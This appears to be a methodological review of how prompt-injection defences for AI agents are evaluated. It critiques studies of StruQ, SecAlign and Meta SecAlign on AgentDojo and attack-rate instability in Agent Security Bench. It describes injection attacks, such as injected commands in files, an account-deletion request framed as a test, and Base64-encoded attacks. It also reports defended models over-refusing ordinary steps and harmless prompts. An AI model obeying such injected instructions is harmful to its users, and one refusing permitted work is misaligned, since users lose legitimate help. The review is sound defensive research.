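The model comes from education research and clinical trials. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of it to 5,313 patients in 24 antidepressant trials. Each patient had scores for 17 symptoms. The symptoms correspond to the tasks here, and the drug to the defence. The drugs helped on average, but the standard deviation of the effect across symptoms was nearly as large as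 the average effect. Most of that variation came from six symptoms, including depressed mood and guilt, that improved more than the others.

A statistician can treat each term as a fixed effect or a random effect. A fixed effect is an unknown number estimated individually, and β is one because the study's goal is to estimate it. Random effects are a set of numbers assumed to come from a common distribution, usually a normal one, whose spread is estimated. Task difficulties and interactions are natural random effects because the tasks represent a wider population of similar tasks. A model with both kinds of effect is called a mixed model.

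Random effects lead to partial pooling, which moves each task's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the task has less data. Suppose a defence reduces performance by 0.5 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between tasks. On one task the observed loss is 2.5 logits, with a standard error of 1. The task's own data get a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 1²), or 0.2, and the pooled estimate is a loss of 0.9 logits. With ten times as many runs of that task, the weight would be 0.71 and the estimate 1.9 logits.

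In simulations by Gilbert and colleagues, ignoring the interaction made standard errors up to 50% too small. For agents, this error grows with the number of runs per task. Suppose an agent solves each of 97 tasks 80% of the time, and the defence effect has a standard deviation of 1 logit between tasks. With one run per task, the standard error of β is about 0.36 logits if the model omits the interaction and 0.37 if it includes it. With ten runs, the standard errors are about 0.11 and 0.15. A researcher who repeats a benchmark many times and assumes the effect is the same for every task will therefore overstate the precision of the estimate for similar tasks in general.

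An interaction can also mislead researchers who test one defence on several models. If the defence does most of its damage on easy tasks, for example, researchers who analyse total scores can wrongly conclude that it harms some agents more than others. When the effect does vary between agents, an IRT model that assumes it is constant can give biased estimates. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) reports substantial bias from such a model in a simulation where the treatment effect averaged 2 units, with a standard deviation of 1 across participants.

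### Mixed models in AI evaluation

No published study appears to have fitted this model to defended and undefended agents. Researchers have used mixed models to evaluate individual language models and to estimate the effects of other changes to an agent.

Keller and colleagues compared mixed models with plain averages for 22 language models on three question sets. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the methods gave similar estimates of each language model's accuracy on questions of that kind. The plain average gave the widest intervals, an average over repeated trials gave narrower ones, and the mixed model, which makes extra assumptions, gave the narrowest.

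The mixed model also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated runs on the same question. NIST describes two sets of questions, word problems about simple tables and questions about whether arguments are logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. Compared with the logic questions, the models answered each table question more consistently, but their success varied more from question to question. Repeated runs would therefore help more with the logic set, and additional questions would help more with the table set.

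Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on small agent datasets in *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. They use Bayesian mixed models, which combine the data with explicit prior assumptions, and argue that partial pooling gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. In their agent example, four models attempt the 165 tasks of GAIA, most of them ten times. The researchers use these results to estimate how much extra reasoning effort helps each model at each of three difficulty levels.

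Changing reasoning effort alters an agent, as adding a defence does, so this example is close to the model above. More effort improved o3-mini's results at all three difficulty levels. For o1, it helped on easy and medium tasks, but the interval for hard tasks included zero. The interaction here is between effort and three broad difficulty levels, whereas a defence may affect only a few tasks within a level.

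On most GAIA tasks, agents passed either every attempt or none. A plain binomial model fits such results poorly. A beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success probability from a shared distribution, fitted better, and Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for agents.

One of their rules is unsafe for trade-off claims. They call two models equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A defended agent that solves 15 of 20 tasks has an interval of about 53% to 89%. Under this rule, it would be equivalent to an undefended agent with an interval of 80% to 84% from a much larger test, even though the data are consistent with a loss of more than 20 points. A claim of no loss needs a non-inferiority margin instead.

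### From logits to percentage points

Suppose a defence lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 on every task. The table shows the resulting drop in success rate, in percentage points, for tasks of different difficulty. The last column gives the number of tasks, rounded to the nearest ten, that each agent must attempt once for 80% power to detect the drop if all the tasks are equally difficult.

| Success without defence (p) | Success with defence | Loss (points) | p(1 − p) | Tasks per agent |
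|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 0.05 | 1,710 |
| 20% | 13.2% | 6.8 | 0.16 | 470 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 12.2 | 0.25 | 260 |
| 80% | 70.8% | 9.2 | 0.16 | 350 |
| 95% | 92.0% | 3.0 | 0.05 | 1,090 |
| 99% | 98.4% | 0.6 | 0.01 | 5,110 |

The same defence therefore lowers the success rate by 12 points on tasks the agent solves half the time and by 3 points on tasks it solves 95% of the time. Even in the most favourable row, detecting the drop takes 260 tasks, more than twice the 97 in AgentDojo.

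The same defence can cause very different losses on two benchmarks where the undefended agent has the same average success rate. If the agent has an 80% chance on every task, the loss is 9.2 points. If it has a 99% chance on four-fifths of the tasks and a 4% chance on the rest, the average is still 80%, but the loss is only 0.8 points. GAIA's all-or-nothing results look more like the second benchmark. A small loss on such a benchmark may be due more to the mix of task difficulties than to the defence.

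Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) put an upper limit on this distortion in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They rescale difficulty to run from 0 to 1 and measure the average distance a benchmark's tasks would have to move to match the mix of difficulties a reader cares about. The score gap between two models can be wrong by at most that distance multiplied by the steepest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If the distance is 0.10 and the gap changes by at most 30 points per unit of difficulty, the distortion is at most 3 points. Of the 25 benchmarks they examined, 10 were at least 0.10 away from an even spread of difficulties.

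Fisher information measures how much a result narrows the estimate of an agent's ability. In the Rasch model, one attempt at a task gives p(1 − p) of information, where p is the agent's chance of passing. The standard error of the ability estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of passing give a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 logits, while a hundred tasks at 99% give about 1 and a standard error of about 1 logit. One task at 50% gives as much information as about 25 tasks at 99%, because the result of a 99% task is nearly certain in advance. In the 2PL, the information is a²p(1 − p), where a is the task's discrimination, so more discriminating tasks give more information at the same p.

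### What two agents can and cannot reveal

Results from only one defended agent and one undefended agent are not enough to calibrate task difficulty. If each agent attempts a task once, the best-fitting difficulty is infinitely low when both succeed and infinitely high when both fail.

They can still estimate a uniform defence effect, β, because task difficulty cancels out of the ratio of two probabilities. The probability that only the undefended agent solves a task, divided by the probability that only the defended agent solves it, is e^−β, so the estimate of β is −ln(tasks lost / tasks gained). In the earlier example with 16 tasks lost and 10 gained, this gives −0.47 logits, with a 95% interval from −1.26 to +0.32. Like the McNemar test, this calculation uses only the discordant tasks.

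Outside data about task difficulty would barely narrow this interval. If the agent solves each task 80% of the time and the defence lowers its log-odds of success by 0.5, knowing every difficulty exactly reduces the variance of the estimated effect by only about 2%, so IRT can't replace a larger comparison. Researchers can still use outside data to choose informative tasks, compare agents that attempted different tasks, and predict what a loss on one benchmark would be on another.

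Those data must include each agent's result on each task. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that benchmark developers should publish such results routinely. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, has suitable data on task success and attack success for each task, from up to 19 undefended models and 26,220 attack runs. But its per-task table reports averages over models, and some tasks have attack results from as few as 12 models. A task that only strong models attempted would look too easy in a plain average. A Rasch fit to the separate results could correct for that.

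When a task has no results yet, researchers have tried to predict its difficulty from the task itself. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding tasks, using the problem statement, the state of the software, the tests and the reference solution. It scores predictions by AUC, the probability that a successful attempt has a higher predicted chance of success than a failed one. On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for predictions based on each agent's average success rate and 0.95 for a model fitted to all the results. On SWE-bench Pro, the AUC was at most 0.70 when the predictor had no results from that benchmark to learn from.

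AUC makes these predictions look better than they are. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) uses results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Krsteski and Meyer therefore compared predicted and actual difficulty rankings within each benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.399 when the predictor was trained on other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 when the benchmark was new. Predictions this weak may help a developer choose which new tasks to try first, but they can't replace real results.

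Human judgement is not a reliable substitute either. NIST reports only a weak relationship between the difficulty labels that GPQA's question writers assigned and how hard the questions are for language models.

#### Scaffold effects as a model for defence effects

Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into separate parts for its language model and its scaffold. Many defences are changes to the scaffold, so a defence's effect could be modelled in the same way. The split model reached an AUC of 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified for language models and scaffolds that were not paired in its training data, close to the 0.949 of a model fitted to all the data.

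This supports adding the two abilities, but it does not show that a scaffold affects every task equally. The split model and the full model both give each task one difficulty for all agents, so comparing them cannot reveal whether a scaffold makes a few tasks harder. Ge and colleagues also warn that the two abilities may stop being additive as developers train models for specific scaffolds.

### Choosing fewer tasks by information

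Because some tasks carry little information, researchers have tried to measure agents with fewer tasks. Adaptive testing estimates the agent's ability after each result and picks the next task that is most informative at that ability. According to Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to recover the score from the full set of items on several of their safety benchmarks.

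Johnson and Helm (2026) measured the errors directly for agents in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*. They fitted a 2PL model to earlier results, leaving out all agents from the tested agent's model family, and then predicted the tested agent's full benchmark score from its results on a few tasks. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Selection | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
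|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Random | 12.7 | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Adaptive | 8.0 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Random | 13.7 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Adaptive | 11.2 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

Adaptive selection helps, but an average error of 3.4 points is too large for most trade-off claims. If the errors for the defended and undefended agents were independent, the average error in their difference would be about 4.8 points. Errors that both agents share would cancel out, but errors caused by the defence's effect on particular tasks would not.

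Interpreting results on adaptively chosen tasks also requires a model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the plain average of 20 such tasks differed from the full score by 13.2 points, compared with 7.3 for 20 random tasks. Adaptive selection tends to pick tasks near a 50% chance of success, so the plain average moves towards 50%.

In tests by Ge and colleagues, adaptive testing began with an ability predicted from the agent's language model and scaffold. That prediction was off by 0.79 logits on average, about as much as an estimate from ten random tasks. The prediction is a useful starting point for ranking agents, but its average error is larger than the effect of a defence that lowers ability by 0.5 logits.

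A simpler method keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, found that, on agent benchmarks, it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the agents' ranking. Across several tests of the selection methods, the best rank correlations with the full benchmark were 0.90 to 0.96.

Predictions of the scores themselves were less reliable. The best method explained 90% of the variance in scores when the new agent's scaffold could appear in the earlier data, but 65% when the scaffold was new. The lower figure is the relevant one for a defence that changes the scaffold. Even the predicted rankings put about one in ten pairs of agents in the wrong order when the scaffold was new, and a defended agent and its undefended version are likely to have similar scores.

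### When a defence breaks one kind of task

In educational testing, a question has differential item functioning if it is harder for one group than for another of the same ability. In the defence model, a task has differential item functioning if its interaction ζᵢ is not zero, because the defence then makes that task harder or easier relative to the others.

Even a change that preserves a question's meaning can have this effect. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares language models' results on translated questions and the English originals. On MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the questions had a significantly different relative difficulty in translation. The average absolute shift was 1.14 logits, although estimation error inflates averages of absolute values.

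*AutoDojo*, which also tested defences on the agent benchmark AgentDyn, reports a similar pattern in attack success. In the GitHub suite, no attack succeeded more than 25.4% of the time against any defence when the user had fully specified the task, but attack success reached 77.8% when the user had left the choice of action open. The suite of everyday tasks did not show this pattern, so the interaction may also differ between suites.

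Assuming a uniform shift can mispredict a defence's effect on other benchmarks, as the filter that blocks bills shows. Suppose the undefended agent solves each of 100 tasks 80% of the time, and the filter always blocks the six that involve bills. The expected success rate falls from 80% to 75.2%. A uniform model treats this as a loss of 0.28 logits on every task, so it predicts the same 4.8-point loss on any other benchmark with the same 80% success rate on each task. The true loss would be zero if that benchmark had no tasks involving bills, and 24 points if they made up 30% of it.

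Selecting tasks by difficulty could hide the loss completely. If ordinary agents nearly always pay bills correctly, those six tasks fall outside the 30% to 70% range, and the shortened benchmark contains none of the tasks that the filter breaks. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that if a change affects only a range of difficulty that contains no tasks, no number of repeated runs can detect it. If a defence instead slightly lowered success at every difficulty, a benchmark made only of tasks of medium difficulty would exaggerate the loss in percentage points.

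Letting the effect vary between tasks is better than assuming a uniform shift, but a normal distribution poorly describes six blocked tasks and 94 unaffected ones. With few runs, partial pooling would also shrink the estimated effects for the six tasks towards the average, making the damage look milder. Gilbert and colleagues add a separate treatment effect for each group of items. A defence study could do the same for tasks that contain payment instructions, if the researchers choose the group before they see the results.

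Finding broken tasks without such a guess takes many runs. Suppose the undefended agent always solves one of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and the defended agent never does. With a Bonferroni correction for testing all 97, each agent would need eight runs of that task for the difference to be significant in an exact test.

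## Defence-trained models compared on 97 agent tasks

Li and Zhao (2026) report in *The Autonomy Tax* that training a model to resist prompt injections makes it much worse at ordinary agent tasks and also worse at refusing attacks. This goes further than claiming a trade-off, because the model loses capability without becoming safer. The ordinary tasks are AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which are enough to establish most of the reported losses. Adding more tasks would not fix the study's main weaknesses.

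### StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign

The study covers three defences, all of which retrain the model instead of filtering what it reads. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses reserved symbols to separate the developer's instruction from outside data. A program deletes those symbols from the data so that an attacker cannot fake them. The model then trains on examples where the data sometimes contain a second instruction and the correct answer responds only to the first. At least half of the examples have no second instruction, to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

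*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) also teaches the model what not to do, by training it to prefer one of two answers to each injected example. Suppose the instruction is to write a Python function, the data is a description of a test for prime numbers, and an attacker has added "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is about dinosaurs. Neither StruQ nor SecAlign, as published, trains the model to refuse.

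SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, and Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-SecAlign* that models trained this way learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's own request. When a user asked one such model to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty answer. To fix this, Meta SecAlign puts about half of the injections at the start of the data. It also takes its training answers from the undefended model, so the defended model does not have to learn another model's style.

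### The losses as counts of tasks

Li and Zhao applied StruQ and SecAlign to two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They also tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained from Llama-3.1-8B. Every agent had ten steps per task and used greedy decoding (temperature 0). A program added an attack-like phrase to each tool output with 30% probability, to test whether suspicious wording alone would disrupt the defended agents. The tasks were harmless but differed slightly from AgentDojo's standard tasks.

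Each published completion rate corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 97.

| Model and defence | Completed without defence | Completed with defence | Loss (points) | 95% interval for the loss | Fisher p-value | Worst-case paired p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StruQ | 84 | 78 | 6.2 | −4 to 17 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama, SecAlign | 84 | 62 | 22.7 | 11 to 34 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
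| Llama, Meta SecAlign | 84 | 83 | 1.0 | −9 to 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral, StruQ | 49 | 14 | 36.1 | 23 to 47 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 49 | 1 | 49.5 | 39 to 59 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Each interval combines the two agents' Wilson intervals, and Fisher's exact test compares their success rates without a normal approximation. Both methods treat the agents as if they had attempted separate tasks. Li and Zhao name these methods in their appendix, but their tables contain no intervals or p-values.

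The paper does not report the task-by-task results required for a paired test, but its totals limit how weak the paired result can be. The undefended Llama agent failed 13 tasks, so SecAlign can have completed at most 13 tasks that the undefended agent failed. In that case, it failed 35 that the undefended agent completed, and the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.002. The last column shows this worst case for each comparison.

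The losses of 22.7, 36.1 and 49.5 points are therefore well beyond sampling error, whatever the task-by-task results were. They would also remain significant after a Holm correction for five comparisons.

StruQ's net loss on Llama is six tasks. The paired p-value is 0.031 if StruQ lost six tasks and gained none, but 0.070 if it lost seven and gained one. Retraining the whole model probably helped on at least one task, which would put the p-value above 0.05. Two runs of the same agent could differ by this much if AgentDojo is about as noisy as SWE-bench. Detecting a true loss of this size with 80% power would take about 240 tasks if 12% of them are discordant (solved by only one of the two models), and about 410 if 20% are.

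Meta SecAlign completed one task fewer than the undefended agent, and it is uncertain whether the defence lowers or raises task completion. Li and Zhao report that the same model completed 87 of the 97 tasks (89.7%), three more than the undefended agent, in an appendix experiment that labelled every tool output as untrusted data.

The comparison also uses the wrong undefended agent. Llama-3-8B completed the 84 tasks, and the study has no AgentDojo result for an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the defence with the difference between two versions of Llama. Running a thousand tasks would measure the combined effect more precisely but would not separate the two.

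### What counts as a completed task

According to the appendix, a task is completed when the agent finishes with a correct result, and is a cascade failure when the agent runs out of steps. A task that the agent finishes with a wrong answer should count as neither. Yet the two rates add up to 100% for all seven agents, which, taken literally, means that the agents got the right answer on all 371 tasks they finished.

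That is hard to believe of models this small, since it would give undefended Llama-3-8B a success rate of 86.6%. On the same 97 user tasks, Chen and colleagues measured 80.4% for GPT-5, 79.4% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, a newer model with nearly nine times as many parameters. The test setups differ, but a likelier explanation is that Li and Zhao counted wrong answers as completed, in which case their completion rate would measure how often an agent stops within ten steps.

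This could distort the comparison in either direction. A defended agent that gives up early with a wrong answer gets credit for the task, which hides a loss. But if the undefended agent often finished quickly with wrong answers, while the defended agent kept trying until it ran out of steps, the true loss would be smaller than 22.7 points. Applying AgentDojo's own success checks to the saved runs would show how large the loss was.

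Li and Zhao also recorded whether each agent's first output was a usable action. On Llama, the undefended agent's first output was usable on 94 tasks, SecAlign's on 51 and StruQ's on 22. These differences are far too large to be chance, and the added phrases cannot explain them because no tool had yet replied. The gaps are the study's best evidence that the training damaged a basic ability.

But StruQ went on to complete 78 tasks, including at least 56 of the 75 it started badly. Li and Zhao argue that a bad first step sets off a cascade, in which the agent retries and fails in the same way until it runs out of steps. For StruQ on Llama, this did not happen in about three-quarters or more of the tasks that started badly.

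Most of StruQ's bad starts were malformed outputs rather than refusals. Li and Zhao's test program removed tags that the model had wrapped around its actions, so that it would not count valid actions as malformed. When they inspected the remaining failures by hand, they found mostly faults other than these tags, though they give no counts.

The published step counts are also inconsistent. Li and Zhao report the share of tasks that ended within 2 steps, after 3 to 5, after 6 to 9, and at the limit of 10. These shares limit what the average number of steps can be, and six of the seven reported averages fall outside the possible range. For the undefended Llama agent, the highest possible average is 4.8 steps, but the reported average is 5.32. For undefended Mistral, the lowest possible average is 6.29, but the reported average is 6.14. The cause may be a harmless mistake, but the cascade argument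 depends on these step counts.

### Different versions of the defences

The version of SecAlign in this study differs from the published method. Li and Zhao describe training on 30,000 examples, and the one example they show teaches the model to refuse. In it, a user asks for the contents of a file that includes an injected command to delete everything. In the preferred answer, the agent says it cannot execute instructions from file contents. Under the original method, the preferred answer would be the contents of the file.

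A model trained to refuse when something looks suspicious may also refuse ordinary steps such as opening a folder. The SecAlign agents refused at the first step on 47% of tasks with Llama and 46% with Mistral. Li and Zhao's StruQ also differs from the original in that it uses XML-style tags and gives instruction text double weight in training.

The developers of the original defences measured utility mostly on single instructions. Chen and colleagues compared models with and without StruQ on 805 general requests, using another language model as the judge. A Llama model scored 67.6% with StruQ and 67.2% without it, while a Mistral model scored 78.7% with StruQ and 80.0% without it. None of these requests involved an agent using tools. In the SecAlign paper, Chen and colleagues warned that they did not know how the method would affect prompts with several legitimate instructions, which agents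 normally receive.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen and colleagues later applied the SecAlign and Meta SecAlign recipes to Llama-3.3-70B and ran the 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks. The undefended model solved 58 tasks, the SecAlign model 6 and the Meta SecAlign model 82. SecAlign lowered the success rate by 53.6 percentage points, with an interval of about 42 to 63. So a separate team also found that SecAlign badly damages an agent, using a much larger model and training answers that were not refusals.

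Meta SecAlign's gain of 24.7 points, with an interval of about 12 to 36, is also too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues describe the gain as specific to Llama-3.3-70B. The undefended model often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated its calls in a loop, and the training removed these faults for reasons that remain unclear. Three other models each solved one or two fewer tasks with Meta SecAlign than without it: 41 against 42 for Qwen3-4B, 85 against 87 for Qwen3.6-27B, and 53 against 55 for Llama 4 Scout.

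Defence training can leave an agent able to solve most of the tasks or only a few, depending on small changes to the training. When the training answers came from the undefended model, moving half of the injections to the start of the data raised the number of solved tasks from 15 to 82. When Chen and colleagues kept the new positions but took the answers from an old OpenAI model, the number fell back to 15.

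### Attacks selected on their outcomes

Li and Zhao used single prompts instead of agent tasks to support the claim that defended models are also less secure. They ran six models on 1,000 prompts and kept 350, of which 289 were attacks and 61 were harmless. Undefended Llama-3-8B refused 82.7% of the attacks, the StruQ version 37.4% and the SecAlign version 26.7%. These drops of 45 and 56 points look conclusive because their margins of error are about 7 points.

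But part of the fall comes from how the researchers picked the attacks. They chose 160 of the 289 because an undefended model had refused them and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because those attacks had got past several defences.

Suppose an undefended model and a defended model are equally secure, and each refuses 400 of 500 attacks. If their failures are unrelated, there are 80 attacks that only the undefended model refuses and another 80 that only the defended model refuses. A researcher who keeps only the first 80 will find that the undefended model refuses 100% of attacks and the defended model refuses none. Collecting more attacks in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around this false result.

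In the actual set, StruQ on Llama refused 131 fewer attacks than the undefended model, and SecAlign refused about 162 fewer. The 160 attacks selected for this pattern could account for nearly all of either drop. Li and Zhao do not report which pair of models each attack qualified on, so the share they do account for is unknown. Most must have qualified on a Llama model, because undefended Mistral refused only 37 of the 289 attacks. On Mistral, where the selection had less influence, StruQ's refusal rate was 5.2 percentage points higher than the undefended model's, and SecAlign's was 6.2 points lower.

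The 61 harmless prompts have a similar problem. Li and Zhao define this group as prompts that the undefended model completes and the defended model refuses. Selecting prompts this way would produce the 0% false-refusal rate for undefended Llama-3-8B and Mistral, so the 70.5% rate for StruQ on Llama does not estimate how often StruQ refuses harmless requests.

Li and Zhao say they built the set as a stress test, to show what kinds of failure occur "rather than estimate overall defense performance on arbitrary attack distributions". That is a good reason to build such a set, and it revealed specific weaknesses, such as vulnerability to attacks encoded in Base64. However, they also conclude in the abstract that defended models perform worse than undefended ones, and a set selected on outcomes cannot support that comparison. The six models' refusal rates on all 1,000 prompts could support it,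 but the paper does not include them.

The scoring also counts against these defences. A model passes an attack only by refusing, so it would fail if it ignored an injected instruction and carried on with the user's task, as StruQ and SecAlign are meant to make it do. Many of the attacks, such as a request for realistic dialogue about hacking for a novel, contain no injection. Chen and colleagues say that SecAlign cannot stop jailbreaks, in which the user makes the harmful request.

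Two rows of the security table seem to come from a different test. They list false-refusal rates of 0.6% for undefended Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2% for Meta SecAlign, but a single refusal among 61 prompts would be 1.6%. The rates match three refusals and one refusal, respectively, among the 500 harmless prompts in the full 1,000-prompt set, which an appendix experiment used.

If so, these two rows are the fairest security comparison in the paper, because nobody selected the prompts based on their outcomes and both models share the same base. Meta SecAlign refused 68.0% of the 500 attacks and undefended Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.6%, a difference of 11.6 points (interval about 6 to 17). But Li and Zhao put these attacks in the user's message, which Meta SecAlign trusts by design. When they moved the attacks to the part of the prompt reserved for untrusted data, Meta SecAlign also refused 79.6%.

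### One trained model for each defence

*The Autonomy Tax* makes a claim about a training method in its subtitle, "Defense Training Breaks LLM Agents". Each trained model is one observation for that claim, however many tasks it attempts. Testing on more tasks would measure the five defended models more precisely, but it could not show how the next model trained this way would perform.

Suppose the true loss varies between trained models with a standard deviation of τ, and testing one model on n tasks adds a variance of v/n. If the testing errors are independent between models, the variance of the average loss over M models is

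(τ² + v/n) / M.

Adding tasks shrinks only the second term in the brackets. In this study, SecAlign reduced performance by 22.7 points on Llama and 49.5 on Mistral, and StruQ reduced it by 6.2 and 36.1. Both pairs suggest a τ of about 20 points, although two values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. With two models, 97 tasks and v = 0.2, the standard error of the average loss is 14.5 points. Unlimited tasks would reduce it only to 14.1, while testing eight models on the same 97 tasks would reduce it to 7.3.

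A significance test across models leads to the same conclusion. As with tasks, a sign-flip test needs at least six trained models that all do worse than their bases to reach significance. The five defended models here would give a p-value of 0.0625 even if they were independent and had the right baselines, and they are not independent because two pairs share a base model.

Training the same model twice can also give different results, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and some of the starting values. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares groups of five models that differ only in their training seed. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score of a small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar test with greedy decoding and a fixed benchmark. The variation from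 retraining was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

A single seed sometimes gives the wrong ranking. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two ways of protecting a model against harmful retraining, RepNoise and BECON. With the first seed, RepNoise had the better harmfulness score after 20 rounds of retraining, 15.7 against 27.5. With the next two seeds, it scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON stayed just below 25. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defence, each trained and tested once, differed by eight points in harmfulness before any attack, which is at least as large as several of the differences between methods in that study.

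Other results hold when the training seed changes. *DACE* (2026) reports three training seeds for each of two safety methods. Their average attack success rates differed by 12.8 points on one benchmark, with standard deviations between seeds of 1.6 and 0.7 points. However, the methods' order on measures of harmless compliance and instruction following was just noise. SecAlign may also be stable. Chen and colleagues trained it five times on one model and saw almost no variation in utility or attack success, though they tested single instructions, not agents.

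The choice of base model and recipe therefore probably matters more than the seed for these defences. A study of defence training in general would need several base models and several training runs on each. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a bootstrap for such designs that resamples both seeds and test items, so its intervals reflect the uncertainty from both.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), adds little evidence about other models. It tested StruQ and SecAlign on Llama 3 and Mistral by putting two harmless exam questions in one prompt. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Llama with StruQ gave no usable answer to 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. With about 1,200 questions, a gap that large is not due to chance. But the Llama prompt placed the second question in the part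 reserved for untrusted data, where both defences train the model to ignore requests, so much of this failure may be intended behaviour.

### How the claim was reused

Three months later, Li and Zhao (2026) used these results in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* as part of a broader argument that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the model is never given information about how much authority the user has granted. They contend that the usual approach reduces capability and makes security worse, and that software outside the model should limit what the agent may do.

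They repeat that defended models fail at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, against 3% for the base model. That range leaves out Meta SecAlign, which failed at the first step on 5 of 97 tasks. They also write that defence training raises timeouts from 13% to as much as 99%, but the 13% is for undefended Llama and the 99% is for Mistral with SecAlign. SecAlign raised timeouts from 13.4% to 36.1% for Llama and from 49.5% to 99.0% for Mistral.

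Li and Zhao's main example of negative security is an agent that deletes a user's account because the request is described as part of a software test. They state that the defended model carries out 78% of such attacks. That figure is StruQ's failure rate on one category of the 289 selected attacks. They also say the agent retrieved the request from an outside source, whereas the March paper presents it as a bare request.

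They conclude that safety training can make a model less safe than its base. A single trained model would be enough to prove this if it did worse on attacks that nobody had selected based on their outcomes. Their stronger conclusion, that no training on inputs and outputs can make actions safe, rests mainly on their theoretical argument, because five trained models cannot rule out every other training recipe. Meta SecAlign is a partial counterexample. Chen and colleagues found that it cut attack success on Llama-3.3-70B from 14.7% to 1.9%, while the model solved more ordinary tasks than before. They also report that attacks adapted to the defence still often succeed.

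## Attack success rates that change with the hash seed and tool order

Attack success rates, which measure safety in a trade-off claim, can depend on incidental settings such as Python's hash seed and the order of the agent's tools. Bounite and Iklassov measured this effect using *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Listing the same tools in a different order changed one agent's attack success rate by 19 points.

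ASB simulates agents in ten scenarios, such as financial analysis and medical advice. In each case, the agent has two ordinary tools for the user's task and one attacker tool. The attacker injects an instruction to call the attacker tool, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls it. Each scenario has 40 attacker tools, which gives 400 cases.

Three of the benchmark's defences against these injections change only the text the model reads. Instructional prevention puts a warning around the user's task, the sandwich defence repeats the task after every tool result, and delimiters mark where the task begins and ends. Zhang and colleagues tested all three on 13 models but reported no margins of error. The median change in attack success was 2.75 points, and only seven of the 39 changes exceeded 5 points. Attack success fell in 20 comparisons and rose in 19. Chance alone would produce such an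 even split, although some defences may make some models more vulnerable.

### How the hash seed changes the tool order

ASB adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan even if the agent did not select it. *Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that attack success against GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.3% when the agent could choose its own tools, so ASB's rates are weak evidence of how often such attacks would work elsewhere.

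The code that adds the tool also scrambles the order of the tools. It puts their names in a Python set, which has no guaranteed order, and then converts the set to a list. The order of the list depends on each name's hash value, a number that Python calculates from the text and a seed. Python draws a new seed each time it starts unless the user fixes one, and ASB does not fix one.

In one case, Llama-3.1-8B plays a psychological counsellor, and the attacker's tool is called DiagnosisManipulation. The attack failed when one hash seed put the tool last in the list and succeeded when another put it first.

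Bounite and Iklassov ran seven openly available models on all 400 cases with three to six seeds each. Their server handled one request at a time at temperature 0. When they repeated a run with the same seed on the same server, the verdict (attack succeeded or failed) was the same for every agent in every case. The table shows the effects of changing the seed or replacing ASB's tool order with an alphabetical one.

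| Agent | Verdicts that differ between two seeds, average | Range of attack success across seeds (points) | Change when the list is sorted instead of reverse-sorted (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2% | 5.0 | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 1.8 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 6.0% | 2.5 | +1.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 5.1% | 2.5 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.0% | 1.8 | +6.5 |
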